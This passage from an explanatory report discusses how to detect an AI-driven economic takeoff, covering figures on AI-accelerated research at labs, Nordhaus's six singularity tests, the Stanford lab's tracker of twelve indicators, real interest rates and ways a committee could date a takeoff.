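| Speed-up of Anthropic's research | less than twofold in August 2026 | Anthropic | progress at other laboratories |
| Rate of progress at Anthropic | about doubled by November, according to Globaia | METR, partly from Anthropic's data | how much of the increase AI caused |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater | how much faster the research goes |
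| OpenAI's annualised revenue | about $50 billion in November 2026 | OpenAI | AI used only inside the company |

Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its own figures. A high figure impresses investors, but one above the twofold criterion could bring demands for stricter safeguards. According to Raj, the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor its main measurements, which would help with this problem, but only at one company. Across the industry, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. A laboratory could therefore hide a sudden acceleration by ceasing to publish.

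## Tracking many indicators instead of one threshold

Government statisticians will go on publishing figures for wages, investment and electricity even if AI companies stop publishing figures about their research. A takeoff should eventually change many of these series together. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposed six tests of whether such changes have begun. He defines a singularity as improvements in computing and AI crossing some boundary after which economic growth keeps speeding up. He dates it from when growth passes 20% a year, the same rate as Davidson's endpoint.

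### Nordhaus's six tests

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet the economy did not grow faster. In an earlier draft of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) explains that production also needs labour, energy and materials, so cheap computing transforms growth only if it can replace them. In his model, output depends on information capital (computers and software), which improves quickly, and on labour, which represents all other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and growth has no upper limit because capital can produce more capital.

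Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even as workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

His tests look for early signs of this process in American data up to about 2015:

| Test | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
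| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | otherwise labour holds growth back | ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | accelerating output is the model's main prediction | negative, since growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | machines take over work that people were paid for | positive |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising ever faster | information capital builds up faster than output | negative, since the ratio fell slowly |
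| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | firms invest in what improves fastest | positive |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology | unmeasured improvements in computers would appear as gains for the industries that use them | negative |

Nordhaus estimated how long the trends behind the two positive results would take to reach a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. Capital's share in the United States was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was "not near".

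These dates are weaker evidence than the tests themselves. A straight-line projection assumes that the trend won't speed up, but trends would speed up in a singularity. Nordhaus also warns that capital's measured share includes depreciation and some income from self-employed people's work, and that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the share's rise.

### The Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson directs, launched the Takeoff Tracker, a set of 12 American indicators. The Lab's launch announcement (2026) describes it as in the spirit of Nordhaus's research. By July the Lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

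Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It drops σ because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also drops unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular estimates, though the Lab hopes to add an indicator based on its GDP-B surveys.

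The Lab dropped the capital-output ratio because it might move in either direction. Firms might build a lot of capital before it raised output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, which would push it down. Nordhaus's own model supports this objection. Near the singularity, output is proportional to capital multiplied by its productivity, so if productivity rises by 10% a year, capital per unit of output falls by about 9% a year. In the model, the ratio keeps rising only if a computer that is twice as good counts as two computers, and even then it approaches a ceiling.

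The Lab also tracks growth in output and labour productivity, the real interest rate, growth in energy use and electricity generation, and two measures of how much of a product's price goes to the owners of capital. It splits information capital into three series. It deliberately leaves out more speculative leading indicators, so Kokotajlo's complaint about GDP also applies to most of the tracker.

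### Capital's share along the supply chain

A factory with hardly any workers may still depend on suppliers with many. Suppose a highly automated factory makes a $100 robot from $70 of parts, and the parts maker buys $20 of metal from a mine:

| | Sales | Inputs bought | Wages | Income to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | $100 | $70 | $5 | $25 |
| Parts maker | $70 | $20 | $40 | $10 |
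| Mine | $20 | $0 | $15 | $5 |
| Total | | | **$60** | **$40** |

Capital receives $25 of the factory's $30 of value added, or 83%. But of the $100 that the customer pays, only $40 goes to owners of capital anywhere along the chain. The Lab calls this 40% the network-adjusted private capital share. For any product it is

n = k + a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + …

where k is the producer's own capital income per dollar of sales, each a is its spending on one input per dollar of sales, and each n on the right is that input's own network-adjusted share. For the robot, this gives 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.214, or 0.40. The formula also works when supply chains loop back on themselves, as when chip factories use computers.

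If the share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work, and their number could grow without more workers. The Lab tracks the share in electronics manufacturing and the highest share in any industry. But both measures are based on income, so they could also rise because chipmakers raised prices during a shortage.

### Real interest rates as a signal

Of the 12 indicators, the real interest rate is the most likely to move before a takeoff, because it reflects what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise long-term real rates whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases, lenders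 become scarce and borrowers have to offer them more. A simple version of the standard formula is

r ≈ ρ + δ + θ·g

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly probability of extinction, g the expected growth of consumption, and θ a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five points.

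In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly wrong.

Competition for wealth could raise interest rates too. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI labour arrives, households will control it in proportion to their wealth. This gives households a reason to hold capital beyond the income it earns, so they want extra interest for lending it. In the baseline scenarios, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

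Others doubt that the formula fits AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will matter less to people in the future. But if AI leads to drugs that add decades of healthy life, people may save more to afford them. Fear of extinction might not reduce saving much, since anyone who spent everything and then survived would be poor.

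Policymakers don't even agree on whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise rates by increasing demand for capital, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks it will hold down inflation and allow lower rates. Nordhaus writes in his draft that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which capital becomes ever more productive.

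Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used market data to test whether news about AI has raised the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four daily estimates during three-day windows around major AI releases. If news about AI had caused the rise, a good part of it should have occurred in these windows, but the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

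Investors may have learned about AI gradually rather than on release days, so this doesn't rule out an effect. But it makes a high interest rate a poor sign of an approaching takeoff unless other evidence also suggests one. The economist Maurice Obstfeld lists deficits, geopolitical tension and deglobalisation alongside AI as possible reasons for higher rates. The tracker uses yields on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, which also include risk premiums, as Poleg notes in *5- and 10-year real interest rates*.

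### How the Lab rates each indicator

The Lab rates every indicator by comparing it with what its own past would lead one to expect:

1. It converts shares into logits, ln(s/(1 − s)), because a share can't exceed 100%. On this scale, a rise from 40% to 50% counts as much as a rise from 90% to 93%.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for autocorrelated errors, meaning that an unusually high year tends to be followed by another.
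3. It uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each, which shows how uncertain the trend is.
4. From each refitted model it simulates the years after 2019. It centres these simulations on the trend's value in 2010 instead of extending the trend.
5. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated ones. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence of transformation, and anything higher is strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and the rest is neutral.

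Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the reading for May 2026 as two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The update of 1 July, the latest available, has two strong, four mild and six neutral:

| Indicator | Rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | neutral |
| TFP growth | neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | neutral |
| Capital's share of income | **strong** |
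| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | neutral |
| Information processing equipment, share of business equipment | mild |
| Software, share of software and R&D | mild |
| Software and R&D, share of private fixed assets | **strong** |
| Real interest rate | mild |
| Growth of primary energy use | neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | mild |

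Only the real interest rate changed category. It had been neutral in the June version of *Tracking the economic singularity*. The Lab's comment on it stayed the same, so it had probably barely passed the 80th percentile. The Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Labour productivity is neutral, although Brynjolfsson argued in February that AI's gains were already arriving.

### What the ratings would show without AI

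Chance alone produces some positive ratings. If each indicator only fluctuated around its 2010 level, 5% of ratings would be strong and 15% mild. Twelve indicators would then average 2.4 positive ratings (0.6 strong and 1.8 mild), compared with six in the July reading.

If the indicators were independent, six or more would be positive about 2% of the time. But many of them overlap. Faster output growth usually means faster productivity growth, and a jump in software investment can raise two of the information-capital shares at once. If the indicators formed four groups of three that always moved together, six or more would be positive 18% of the time. The real overlap is somewhere between these two cases, so the number of positive ratings is at most modest evidence that anything has changed.

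The comparison with 2010 matters more than chance. Suppose an index stands at 100 in 2010 and rises by one point a year, and its simulated one-year averages have a standard deviation of 5. The line for mild evidence is then about 104 and the line for strong evidence about 108. The index reaches 110 in 2020, so it counts as strong evidence of an AI transformation two years before ChatGPT's release, although it is rising no faster than before. Even if it had stopped rising at 109 in 2019, it would count as strong evidence every year after that.

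The Lab deliberately counts a persistent trend or a lasting gain as evidence, because capital's share could approach 100% through decades of steady growth without ever departing from its trend. The Lab also requires an indicator that had been falling to recover before it counts. If the Lab instead compared the indicator with an extension of its falling trend, it could look like evidence of transformation just by levelling off.

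| After 2019, the indicator | Compared with its 2010 level | Compared with its extended trend |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising at the old pace | positive | neutral |
| stops falling | neutral or contradictory | positive |
| rises much faster than before | positive | positive |

The drawback is that a strong rating doesn't show that anything new has happened. The Lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend. Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising by almost half a percentage point a year between 2000 and 2015, long before language models could have caused the rise. Publishing both comparisons would help readers distinguish an old trend from a new one. The Lab also records its ratings over time, so it could show which indicators were already strong before ChatGPT.

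### From a panel to a date

A panel of indicators doesn't by itself date a takeoff. Using the first strong rating as the start would be unreliable, because with 12 independent indicators and no real change, at least one would be strong 46% of the time. Counting strong ratings is better, but overlapping series could produce a majority even if productivity hadn't changed.

The committee that dates American recessions follows several monthly series, including those that Chinn (2022) charts. A committee to date a takeoff could sort the 12 indicators into five groups: growth, capital's share, information capital, energy and interest rates. It might declare a takeoff only if the growth group and at least two others were rated strong. If each group had an independent 5% chance of a strong rating in a year without a takeoff, the committee would raise a false alarm in about one such year out of 1,400.

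The groups wouldn't be independent, though. A boom in building data centres could raise output, information equipment, electricity generation and interest rates together, even if using AI brought no benefit. The committee could guard against this by requiring growth in TFP, which such a boom wouldn't necessarily raise. It could also require the ratings to last three years, as in the repaired threshold.

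The growth group also needs a minimum for how far growth must rise. If annual productivity growth varied around 1.5% with a standard deviation of one point, 3.1% would count as strong, and the United States reached 3.0% in 2024. The committee could instead require growth at least two percentage points above its previous average, then use the other groups to help judge whether AI was the cause. A recovery from recession can raise productivity growth by that much for a year or two, but there is no obvious reason it would push the network-adjusted capital share in electronics towards 100%.

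A date chosen this way would apply only to the United States. In July 2026 the committee would have had no date to set, because all three growth indicators were neutral.
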